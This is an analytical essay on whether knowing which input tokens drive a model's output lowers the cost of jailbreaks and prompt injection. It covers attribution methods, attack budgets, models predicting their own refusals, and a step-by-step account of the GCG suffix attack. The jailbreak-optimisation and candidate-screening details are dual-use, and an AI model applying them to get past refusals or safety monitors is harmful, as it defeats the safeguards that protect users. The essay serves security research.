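# Does knowing which tokens control a language model's output make prompt attacks cheaper?

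## Token influence and the cost of an attack

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some tokens in an input affect the output much more than others. For example, removing "not" from a film review may reverse a model's verdict on the film, while removing "the" usually has no effect. Researchers measure this influence to debug models and to trace where an answer came from. An attacker might want the same measurements because the tokens that control a model's behaviour seem like the ones worth changing.

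Prompt attacks often target a model's refusals. Developers train a model to continue text, then train it on examples and ratings of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. The model learns a tendency to refuse, with a fairly sharp divide between the requests it refuses and those it answers. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, put 300 requests to four large models and found that each model either nearly always refused a given request or nearly always answered it, with at most one request per model falling in between.

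A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces prompt injection to the way applications join untrusted text to a trusted prompt. A monitor is a classifier or second model that checks another model's inputs, outputs or actions. It also turns tokens into a score, so the same measurements apply.

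### Measuring influence

The direct way to measure influence is ablation: remove part of the input and see what changes. Write x for the input, M(x) for the model's output and s for the part in question. The model's sensitivity to s is then

d(M(x), M(x without s)),

where d is some measure of the difference between two outputs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use this definition on multiple-choice questions that end with a planted hint, such as "Hint: B". Here s is the hint, and d records whether the model's answer changes. If the model picks B with the hint and C without it, the hint was decisive. If it picks B both times, the sensitivity is zero.

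A finer d uses probabilities. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) measures the drop in the log-probability of the model's original response. A drop in probability from 0.5 to 0.05 scores 2.3, and a drop from 0.5 to 0.45 scores 0.1.

There are several ways to remove a token. One can delete it and close the gap, block the model's attention to it, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, or replace it with a padding token, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models that predict each token from the ones before it are not trained to treat padding as an absence of information. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the unfamiliar padding rather than from the loss of the token.

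Redundancy causes a different problem. If either of two words is enough to produce the output, deleting only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore delete random subsets, dropping each part with probability one half, and use the results to fit a weight for every part.

(The word "sensitivity" has a second use in this literature. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, alter an input several times and report the share of predictions that depart from the most common one. That measures how steady the model is on the whole input, without locating the tokens responsible.)

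The gradient can substitute for deletion and takes less computation, but it measures something different. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient ∂f/∂x_j gives the rate at which a chosen score f changes as each number in token j's embedding changes slightly. Lu and colleagues add up the absolute values of these rates to get one influence score per token. A single backward pass through the network gives scores for every position, whereas deletion needs a separate run for each.

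But a gradient is the slope at one point, so it describes only the effect of small changes, and one token can't be changed into another in small steps. Replacing "beach" with "museum" jumps from one embedding to another, and the slope at the start can be a poor predictor of the score at the end. The gradient is most misleading where the score has levelled off. A classifier that is 99.9% sure of its label may have a gradient near zero at a word whose deletion would flip that label. *GrAInS* (2025) lists this saturation, along with instability, among the weaknesses of plain gradients. A common remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight path from a blank baseline to the real token, so someone must again choose what counts as blank. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, plain gradient scores predicted the effects of deletion less well than a method they had trained on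 deletions.

### Position, replacement and outcome

Talk of "knowing which tokens matter" runs together three things that an attacker might know:

- **Position:** which of the tokens now in the input control the output.
- **Replacement:** which substitute for a token would move the output in a wanted direction.
- **Outcome:** whether a complete prompt will succeed.

An attacker who knows which token to change must still find a replacement. An ablation score gives each token one number, which measures only the effect of removing it. The attacker needs to compare the token with every other token that could take its place, and model vocabularies hold roughly 30,000 to 150,000 tokens.

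Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open models to edit a text just enough to flip the label the model had given it. One task used film reviews, and the other asked whether one sentence follows from another. In one condition, the model first listed the words behind its label and could then edit only those words. Compared with the plain request, this raised the flip rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in the other nine. The average rose from 62% to 63%. The models' lists may have been wrong, so this does not cleanly test whether correctly knowing which words matter helps. Still, the three largest Qwen models, which flipped their labels at least 80% of the time without a list, did worse with one on both tasks.

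Small edits matter to an attacker because changing a request too much changes its meaning. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on tasks with few enough possible inputs to check them all, such as predicting income from age and education. When asked for any edit that would flip their own prediction, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such edit, they tended to make changes too small to flip the prediction. On the income data, the share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

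*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that some attribution scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model responds when a feature changes. The théorem covers methods, such as integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the total change in output from the baseline and whose scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of the separate scores. This is a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how often the scores help in practice.

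Knowing a prompt's outcome in advance would help an attacker most, because they could screen candidates privately and send only one that would work. Gondil asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then made the request in a new conversation. The predictions were right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. On requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. An attacker's half-working prompts probably belong to this group. Gondil tested only plain requests, not jailbreaks, so accuracy on attack prompts could be even lower.

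### Who holds the knowledge

The simplest source of information about which tokens control the output is the target model itself. Anyone who can send it a message can ask which words mattered, though the answer may be false. Another source is an explainer model, a second model trained to predict facts about the target's computation. An attacker who cannot see inside the target may instead analyse a surrogate, an open model that stands in for it, and hope that both respond to the same tokens. Analysis tools can also measure the effect of deleting tokens, or compute gradients or attention scores.

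These sources require different levels of access to the system. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its weights, and a black-box attacker as one with little more than the ability to send queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

How useful a prediction is depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker can delete tokens and compute gradients on private hardware, so predicting the results only saves computation. A black-box attacker has to query the model to test each deletion, and so has more to gain from a prediction but fewer ways to get a reliable one.

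AT2, built by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, shifts computation from each attribution to an initial training stage. It learns which of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, best predict the effects of deleting tokens. Training takes roughly 64,000 runs of the model. After that, each attribution takes less than half the time of one run, while deletion methods of similar quality need at least 32 runs. AT2 therefore saves computation overall after about 2,000 attributions, but using it requires access to the model's internal values.

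### What an attack costs

Of the resources an attack uses, queries are the easiest to count. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by their success rate within a fixed number of queries to the target model, and the ranking depends on that number. With five queries allowed on one Llama model, an attack that uses a second language model to refine its prompts succeeded on 60.5% of goals, compared with 43.5% for one that resamples random variations. With 100 queries, the random attack succeeded on 96% and the refining attack on 91.5%.

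Measuring the computation an attack uses can lead to a different conclusion. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count the arithmetic operations in every pass through the target, the attacker's own model and the judge. A forward pass takes about 2NL operations for a model with N parameters and a text of L tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack that uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries 128 candidates at each step in their set-up. Against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per prompt to reach a 50% success rate, while ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion.

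He et al. object that a single total of operations doesn't show how exposed the attacker is, and that outsiders can't measure it for closed models. Ehghaghi et al. object that counting queries treats them all as requiring the same amount of computation. Both objections are right, which is a reason to report operations and queries separately. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates the cost in dollars, from the price of each query and the share of candidate jailbreaks that work.

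The expertise an attack requires is harder to quantify. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found jailbreaks that work across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Information could matter if it let a novice do an expert's work, even if it saved no queries.

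Attackers also risk detection, and later queries are riskier than early ones. Providers set rate limits and look for abuse, and He and colleagues note that repeated hostile queries can get an account suspended.

### A fair comparison

Testing whether token influence helps an attack requires running the attack with and without that information, on the same target and goals and with the same budget and judge. Success alone is not enough evidence, because the attack might have worked without the information. A good control runs the same procedure with shuffled influence scores, so any gain over the control must come from the real scores being correct.

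The cost of getting the information belongs in the sum as well. If the attack costs C₀ without the information and C₁ with it, and the information costs K to produce and serves n attacks, the saving per attack is

C₀ − (C₁ + K/n).

Even a positive saving may not matter, because the attacker can use another method. The second comparison is therefore with the most efficient attack that ignores token influence, which can need very few queries. The most query-efficient method that He and colleagues tested, which rewrites requests with a second language model, succeeded on 98.7% of goals across five targets after an average of 3.9 calls to the target, though it also made many calls to the attacker's own model. Against those targets, knowledge of token influence could save at most a few queries per goal.

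### A twelve-word example

Suppose a travel company runs a topic classifier on its customers' messages, and a customer writes, "Could you suggest a quiet beach near Lisbon for my parents' anniversary?" The classifier returns "travel" with a score of 0.94. An attacker wants to reword the message so that the classifier returns "family" instead, without changing the request.

This person finds the decisive words by sending the full message once and then twelve versions, each missing a different word, for a total of 13 queries. Suppose removing "beach" or "Lisbon" lowers the score sharply and removing any other word barely changes it. With a correct ranking of the words in advance, this person could have skipped the twelve extra queries.

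The replacements are still to find. With 50 plausible substitutes for each of the two words, there are 2,500 pairs to try.

| Step | Queries without a ranking | Queries with a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Score the full message | 1 | 1 |
| Delete each word in turn | 12 | 0 |
| Try pairs of substitutes | up to 2,500 | up to 2,500 |
| Total | up to 2,513 | up to 2,501 |

The ranking saves about half a percent of the worst-case query total. If the attacker can use the score to improve the two words one at a time, testing the substitutes takes only 100 queries, and the ranking saves 12 of 113 queries, about 11%.

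The ranking saves an attacker only twelve queries, because twelve deletions, at one query each, would narrow the search just as much. The saving appears to exceed 160,000 queries if the comparison is with an attacker who has no idea which two words matter and so faces 66 possible pairs of positions and 165,000 combinations of substitutes.

The number of queries a ranking saves depends just as much on the rival method when the classifier returns a label and no score. Suppose either "beach" or "Lisbon" alone is enough for "travel". Deleting any one word then leaves the label unchanged, and going on to try every pair brings the total to as many as 79 queries. With a ranking, two queries are enough, one on the full message and one with both words deleted. A binary search without the ranking takes at most nine, including one on the full message. It deletes longer or shorter stretches from the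 start of the message, halving the range each time, and finds the later of the two words in at most four queries. The same search from the other end finds the earlier word in at most four more. The ranking therefore saves up to 77 queries compared with trying every pair, but at most seven compared with the binary search.

A ranking can save more queries on longer inputs, since deleting words one at a time from a 2,000-word document takes 2,001 queries, though deleting random subsets can greatly reduce that number. In the short example, a predictor that reliably put a working substitute among its top five for each word would cut the 2,500 pairs to 25, saving about 200 times as many queries as the ranking does.

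## How well models can report what controls their output

If a model could state which parts of an input determined its answer, an attacker could skip the deletions. Models do this badly without training for it. Training makes them much better, but researchers have mostly tested trained models on one narrow task.

### Training an explainer

In a study that first appeared in November 2025, Li and colleagues train an explainer model to predict how removing part of an input would affect the answer, which makes its explanations checkable. They measure the effect of the removal and record it as a fixed sentence stating either that the answer would stay the same or what it would change to. The explainer learns to produce this sentence from the input and a question about what would happen without that part.

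Write r(x, s) for the recorded sentence and p for the probability that the explainer gives it. The training loss is

L = −average of log p(r(x, s) | x, s),

where the average runs over the training examples. An explainer that gives the true outcome a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 on that example, and one that gives it 0.05 incurs a loss of 3.0. The loss rewards correct forecasts of an experiment, however the explainer arrives at them.

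The questions with planted hints came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and each hint named one of the four options at random. The main target was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained two explainers on 12,642 questions, one starting from Qwen3-8B and one from Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another company. They tested both on 1,395 new questions. The hint had changed Qwen's answer on 929 of those, or two thirds.

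They also ran the test in reverse, with Llama as the target. The table gives three scores, all out of 100. Exact match requires the explainer to get right both whether the answer changes and what it is without the hint. The has-changed score covers only whether the answer changes, and averages an accuracy measure called F1 over the changed and unchanged cases. Content match covers only what the answer is without the hint.

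| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Has-changed | Content match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.1 | 33.4 | 15.5 |

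The best explainer for each target model was a trained copy of that model, by 25 points for Qwen but only 7 for Llama. These margins come from different tests, because the researchers worded the hints differently to get enough cases where the hint changed the answer and enough where it didn't. Qwen's hint stated the answer outright, while Llama's presented it as the answer to a "previous, unrelated question" and changed Llama's answer only 37% of the time.

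Untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It named the right letter in 96.4% of the cases where the hint made no difference and in 10.3% of the cases where it did. In effect, it assumed that hints don't matter. (The 8.9% exact match looks too low beside these figures. A model that nearly always answers "unchanged", and nearly always has the right letter when that is true, should be exactly right on about a fifth of the questions or more.)

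Some of this reluctance to predict a change might come from the prompt. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, a 2026 study of models that read text and images, asked them whether a missing input would change their answer. It warns that a low rate of predicted change is ambiguous when the prompt presents an unchanged answer as the expected one. Li and colleagues used a prompt without this cue, but they report only one wording.

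### What the hint test leaves out

An exact match of 83.4% is impressive, but it shows much less than full self-knowledge. The explainer starts as a copy of the target model and changes during training while the target stays frozen, so by the end it is no longer quite the same as the model it describes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strict sense, but argue that explaining the original model is more useful.

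The hints are also short, take one form for each target, and always appear in the same place. More importantly, the question identifies the hint, so the explainer only has to judge whether it affects the output. An attacker who doesn't know which words in a long prompt caused a refusal has to find them, which is harder. Li and colleagues tested no attacks, although they suggest that the same training could help to "surface adversarial triggers", meaning inputs that set off unwanted behaviour.

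Two later studies relax these limits. In *Introspective Coupling*, a follow-up by a team that overlaps with Li's, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) let the explained model change. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its own earlier behaviour, with an added loss term that kept its ordinary answers close to that behaviour. The answers still drifted a little. On the hint questions where the drift made the old explanation wrong, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time, even though all its training examples described the old behaviour. Without the extra term, the answers drifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

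One of their tasks tests something close to what an attacker would want to know. A system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) gives the user a role, and the model has to predict whether it would still refuse or comply without that role. When drift had made the old and new explanations differ, the model's explanation fitted its current behaviour 63% of the time. This was the lowest score of the three tasks; the third, on moral judgements, reached 82%. Guo and colleagues note that judging a refusal from a free-form reply is much harder than comparing single letters. They trained each model on one task with one kind of cue, so it's unclear whether a model could learn to explain its behaviour more generally.

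In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied causes found in ordinary use instead of planted hints. Their system samples 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and flags odd behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the output range of a short function in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30.

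The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed the rate by at most 15. Both models improved substantially on new cases. They also improved on planted hints, which were not part of this training.

Success with hints alone can be misleading. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work by Hase and Potts, whose training method gained 35 points in the hint setting but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

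Even in this broader test, the model judges an edit that someone gives it. The researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is closer to finding the cause unaided. These explanations helped weaker models predict the effect of edits but made other, stronger models worse at it, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

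Li and colleagues read their results as support for the privileged access hypothesis, which is that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can learn to explain it. This affects what an attacker needs. If the hypothesis is true, the best explainer for a closed model is a copy of that model, which only the developer has. If it is false, an outsider could do just as well by training an ordinary open model on the closed model's replies.

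A model that seems to know its own internal state can be inferring it from evidence anyone could see. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment by Song and colleagues on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Models generally reported a low temperature when they were asked to write a "factual" sentence and then report the setting. Their reports followed the style of the text, whatever the real temperature was.

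The standard test therefore trains two models on the same data about one of them. Binder and colleagues had both predict how that model would behave in hypothetical situations, and it predicted itself more accurately than the other model did, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Song and colleagues replied that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and that each model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

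Some of Li and colleagues' own results fit Song's account, because they suggest that a close relative of the target model can explain it as well as the target's own copy, and sometimes better. In another experiment, explainers described features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are directions in its internal values that respond to a certain kind of text. The target's own copy scored 76.2 out of 100, Llama-3-8B, an earlier release with the same architecture, scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its own copy scored 43.5, while a version with extra training to follow instructions scored 57.1.

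Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a related objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A model's internal values are already in the form its later layers use, while any other model must first learn to translate them. They conclude that the advantage Li and colleagues found when models explain themselves follows from the architecture and is not evidence of introspection. This argument is convincing for the feature experiment, where the explainer receives the target's internal values directly, but it applies less well to the hint test, where the explainer reads only text.

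The hint test has a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out its own answer to the question without the hint, while Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong, and how. Singh and colleagues discuss this kind of self-simulation in connection with Binder's result. They accept it as privileged access, since an outsider can't read the simulated answer off the prompt, but they deny that it involves any monitoring of internal states. That distinction needn't matter to an attacker, who only cares whether the prediction is right and who can make it.

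Singh and colleagues also re-examined two studies in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal values. Simple classifiers that saw only the embeddings of the input words did at least as well as the models. In one comparison on Llama-3-70B, the classifier was right 50% of the time and the model 46%. Anyone with the input could therefore predict the labels about as well as the models could, without private information.

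One well-controlled positive result comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to choose between pairs of items, such as flats or refrigerators, using random weights on five attributes. The weights never appeared in the training text. When asked how heavily it weighed each attribute, the model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Training it to report its weights accurately in some areas raised the correlation to 0.74 in others. Before it was trained on the choices, the model couldn't guess the weights. But anyone who could sample enough of the trained model's choices could estimate the weights by regression, as the researchers did.

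In ordinary explanations the self-advantage is small. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases drawn mostly from tables of data about people, such as patients and employees. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the first model's explanation. They scored the explanations by

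(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes. The scores ran from 11% to 37%. When the researchers swapped in an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. About nine tenths of the benefit was therefore available from a model with no inside knowledge.

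Karvonen and colleagues found no self-advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data about themselves and about each other, and for each target, the other model did as well as the target itself. Li and colleagues used nearly the same pair of models, so the disagreement probably comes from the task. In the hint test, the model has to give the target's answer to an exam question, which a copy of the target can get by answering the question itself. Simulating a whole reply to an edited prompt before answering yes or no may be much harder.

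*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right. The 25-point margin on Qwen is the largest in these comparisons of predicted behaviour, and it comes from a task that suits a copy unusually well. An attacker who must use a different model as the explainer would probably lose fewer than 25 points on most tasks, and perhaps none.

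### Edits that flip an answer

Explaining a decision through an edit asks more of a model, because it must choose both the position and the replacement. Mayne and colleagues, whose 2025 study found that models change either too much or too little, also measured the size of the overshoot. Since they had each model's prediction for every possible input, they knew the nearest input x* that would flip the prediction for x. For a proposed edit x′ that did flip it, they measured

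excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

where d runs from 0 to 1, the full span of the dataset.

When asked for any edit that would flip its prediction, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but overshot by 0.16 on the income data, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. To make a house count as expensive, it chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, which is sure to work but shows almost nothing about where the boundary lies. When asked for the smallest edit, o3 succeeded only about 40% of the time, but overshot by 0.02 or less when it did. Averaged over all seven models, 2.9% of edits exactly matched the nearest input that would flip the prediction when the models were asked for any edit, and 14.9% did when they were asked for the smallest. No model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

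The models don't seem to try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces, a version of DeepSeek-R1 never made such an attempt, and it often referred to the boundary as if it belonged to some other model. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised the share of working edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers also checked other explanations for the failed edits. Unstable boundaries are an unlikely cause, because 91.4% of one model's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. Difficulty measuring distance also seems unlikely, because o3 picked the nearest of four options every time in a separate test.

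Newer results on ordinary text are more encouraging. Kalyvas and colleagues found that each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of edits that flipped the model's own label, after controlling for dataset, model family and prompt style. The edits stayed close in meaning to the original text, but the study couldn't measure how much larger they were than the smallest edit that would have worked, because nobody can list every possible film review. The result weakens the claim that models can't produce modest edits that work, but leaves open whether they can locate their decision boundaries.

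### Predicting a refusal

Gondil compared models' predictions of their own refusals with what they then did, using three wordings of each of the 300 requests, or about 900 prompts per model. The requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, from plainly safe to plainly harmful. Each prediction included a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

Gondil measures the predictions with a statistic from signal detection theory. A hit is a refusal that the model predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that didn't happen. The sensitivity is

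d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a rate to a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero, and a model with 95% hits and 5% false alarms scores 3.3. The measure separates a model's ability to tell the two cases apart from any general leaning towards predicting refusal.

| Model | d′ | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
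| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% | 0.216 | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 89.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. d′ alone isn't enough to judge a model's predictions. Llama separated the cases about as well as the Claude models, but was so biased towards predicting refusal that it was right on only 68.7% of the requests it nearly always answered. Sonnet 4.5 made top-confidence predictions for 85% of the requests, and almost all of them were right. GPT-5.2's confidence was a poor guide to when it was wrong, since it made 80% of its errors with top confidence.

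These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability to predict their own refusals. Many of the requests were so clearly safe or so clearly harmful that any observer could have guessed the outcome, and Gondil ran no comparison with an outside model. The models refused requests at the third level of harm, which was meant to be borderline, only 0.3% of the time. On requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, d′ fell to between 0.5 and 2.1.

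Accuracy also depends on how refusal is defined. GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8% when partial refusals count as compliance, because the model often declines part of a request and helps with the rest. An attacker who wants a full answer needs to predict whether the model will help fully or only in part.

### What an attacker could take from each ability

A trained explainer saves an attacker who holds the target's weights only the two runs needed to test a phrase directly. Karvonen and colleagues similarly note that, in their own task, anyone who can sample from the model can run the experiment instead of predicting its result. They also gave an AI agent three tools that translate the model's internal values into words or labelled features, but the agent predicted the effects of edits no better than it had from the transcript alone.

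A black-box attacker must query the target to collect data for training a predictor. Li and colleagues' 12,642 training questions needed about 25,000 runs of the target, one with the hint and one without for each question. If every later prediction is right and saves two queries, the attacker needs about 12,600 predictions to save as many queries as training used, so training isn't worthwhile for someone attacking only a few goals. A strong general model asked to guess from the transcript needs no training queries. In Karvonen's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 did this about as well as the models trained to predict themselves. On new cases, the trained models scored within 0.03 of it on a 0-to-1 measure of how well a predictor ranks true claims above false ones.

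Asking the target to explain its answer takes a single query, and some attacks feed such explanations into the next attempt. In a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the accuracy of predictions about a model's answers by 4 to 11 percentage points. Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 explained its answer to a driving dilemma by citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians. An attacker can tolerate that error rate because a misleading explanation wastes only a query or two. However, the models in these cases had no evident reason to mislead, and the researchers leave open how honest explanations are when a model does have one.

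Edits proposed by the model would be more useful to an attacker than positions alone, because they also supply the replacements. But the large edits that models make reliably would usually change what the request asks for, and smaller edits that preserve the request often fail to change the output. Neither study of edits asked models for one that would turn a refusal into compliance, so it is unknown how much this problem would limit such attacks.

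A refusal prediction could screen candidate prompts, but only if the attacker can get it without querying the target. Suppose one candidate in ten works, and a predictor correctly classifies 75% of both the working and the failing ones, roughly the Claude models' accuracy on their uncertain requests. Out of 100 candidates, the attacker would keep, on average, 7.5 of the 10 that work and 22.5 of the 90 that don't. Sending only those 30 takes four queries per success instead of ten.

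If the target itself makes the predictions, the attacker uses one query on each of the 100 candidates before attempting any attack. That brings the total to 130 queries for 7.5 successes, or about 17 per success, which is worse than sending every candidate unscreened. The provider also sees the text of every candidate, including those the attacker would have discarded. Reducing the number of queries per success depends on a private predictor that stays accurate on jailbreak prompts, and none of these studies built one.

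## How gradients shortlist replacement tokens

A trained explainer predicts the effect of removing a phrase, but an attacker still has to find a replacement. An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients to look for one. One backward pass through the network scores every token in the vocabulary at every position, estimating how the output would change if that token went there. GCG, on which many later white-box attacks build, uses these scores to decide which swaps to try. It's less clear how much the scores help, because GCG did about as well in one experiment that replaced the gradient-based choices with random ones and changed nothing else.

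### From single characters to suffixes

The method began with small text classifiers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a network that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. In one case, changing one letter in a story about the township of Soweto switched the network's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

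Finding such a change by trial means running the classifier on every possible substitution, which takes about L × V runs for a text of L characters and an alphabet of V symbols. HotFlip estimates the effect of every substitution from one forward pass and one backward pass. To combine several changes, it uses a beam search, which keeps the b most promising edited texts at each of r steps. This takes on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes, while testing every change exactly would take on the order of brLV forward passes.

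With a beam size of 10 and a limit of 10% on the characters it could change, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When success required only 50% confidence, it changed 4.2% of the characters on average.

Attacks that replaced whole words were much harder than those that changed characters. Readers can understand a word with a typo, but replacing "good" with "bad" changes the meaning of a film review. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only substitutes with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and did not replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

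GCG avoids the problem of preserving meaning. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the harmful request unchanged and added a string of tokens after it, called a suffix, which can be gibberish. This also removes most of the need to know which tokens matter, because the attacker can change any token in the suffix. The hard part is choosing the replacements.

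The attack needs a number to minimise. Zou and colleagues used

L = −log p(target | request and suffix),

where the target is the opening of an answer that agrees to the request. They found that a model which begins by agreeing usually carries on and answers.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Write eᵢ for the embedding of the token now at position i, eᵥ for the embedding of a possible replacement v, and gᵢ for the gradient of the loss with respect to eᵢ. The estimated change in the loss from making the swap is

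ΔL ≈ gᵢ · (eᵥ − eᵢ),

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. A negative value predicts that the swap will lower the loss. This is called a first-order estimate because it extends the slope at the current token in a straight line.

The current embedding eᵢ is the same for every candidate at a position, so it can be dropped and candidates ranked by gᵢ · eᵥ without changing their order. HotFlip and GCG get these products by writing each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the token present and 0 everywhere else. In the gradient with respect to that vector, the entry for token v equals gᵢ · eᵥ. A single backward pass is therefore enough to rank the whole vocabulary at every position.

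A small example shows how the ranking can go wrong. Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and the loss at the point (x, y) is (x − 1)² + (y − 1)². The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 2 and the gradient is (−2, −2). There are two possible replacements:

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (3, 0) | −6 | +3 |
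| Token B | (1, 1) | −4 | −2 |

The estimate prefers A, which raises the loss from 2 to 5. Token B would have brought it down to zero.

With this loss, the true change equals the estimate plus the squared length of the step, which is 9 for A and 2 for B. More generally, if the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the estimate is off by at most β/2 times the squared length of the step. The estimate is therefore most reliable for tokens whose embeddings are close to the current token's, but swapping in those tokens often changes the output least.

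### One step of GCG

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens. Each step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best scores, for a total of 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each one to get its exact loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss and start again.

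GCG runs 512 exact evaluations per step, or 256,000 over 500 steps. With 20 token positions to change and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 single swaps at each step, so testing them all for one step would take more evaluations than GCG's whole run.

The exact evaluation limits the damage from bad estimates. If tokens A and B from the example were both among the 512, the attack would measure both and choose B. The attack wastes one evaluation on a token that the gradient overrates, and it may never test one that the gradient underrates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), which replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one, argues that the scores only have to get enough useful tokens into the shortlist.

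GCG picks positions to change at random, without using the gradient. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) describes a variant that uses the gradient to choose positions too. It changes a token only if the gradient entry for that token is positive, which suggests that the token is raising the loss, and skips other positions to avoid wasting computation.

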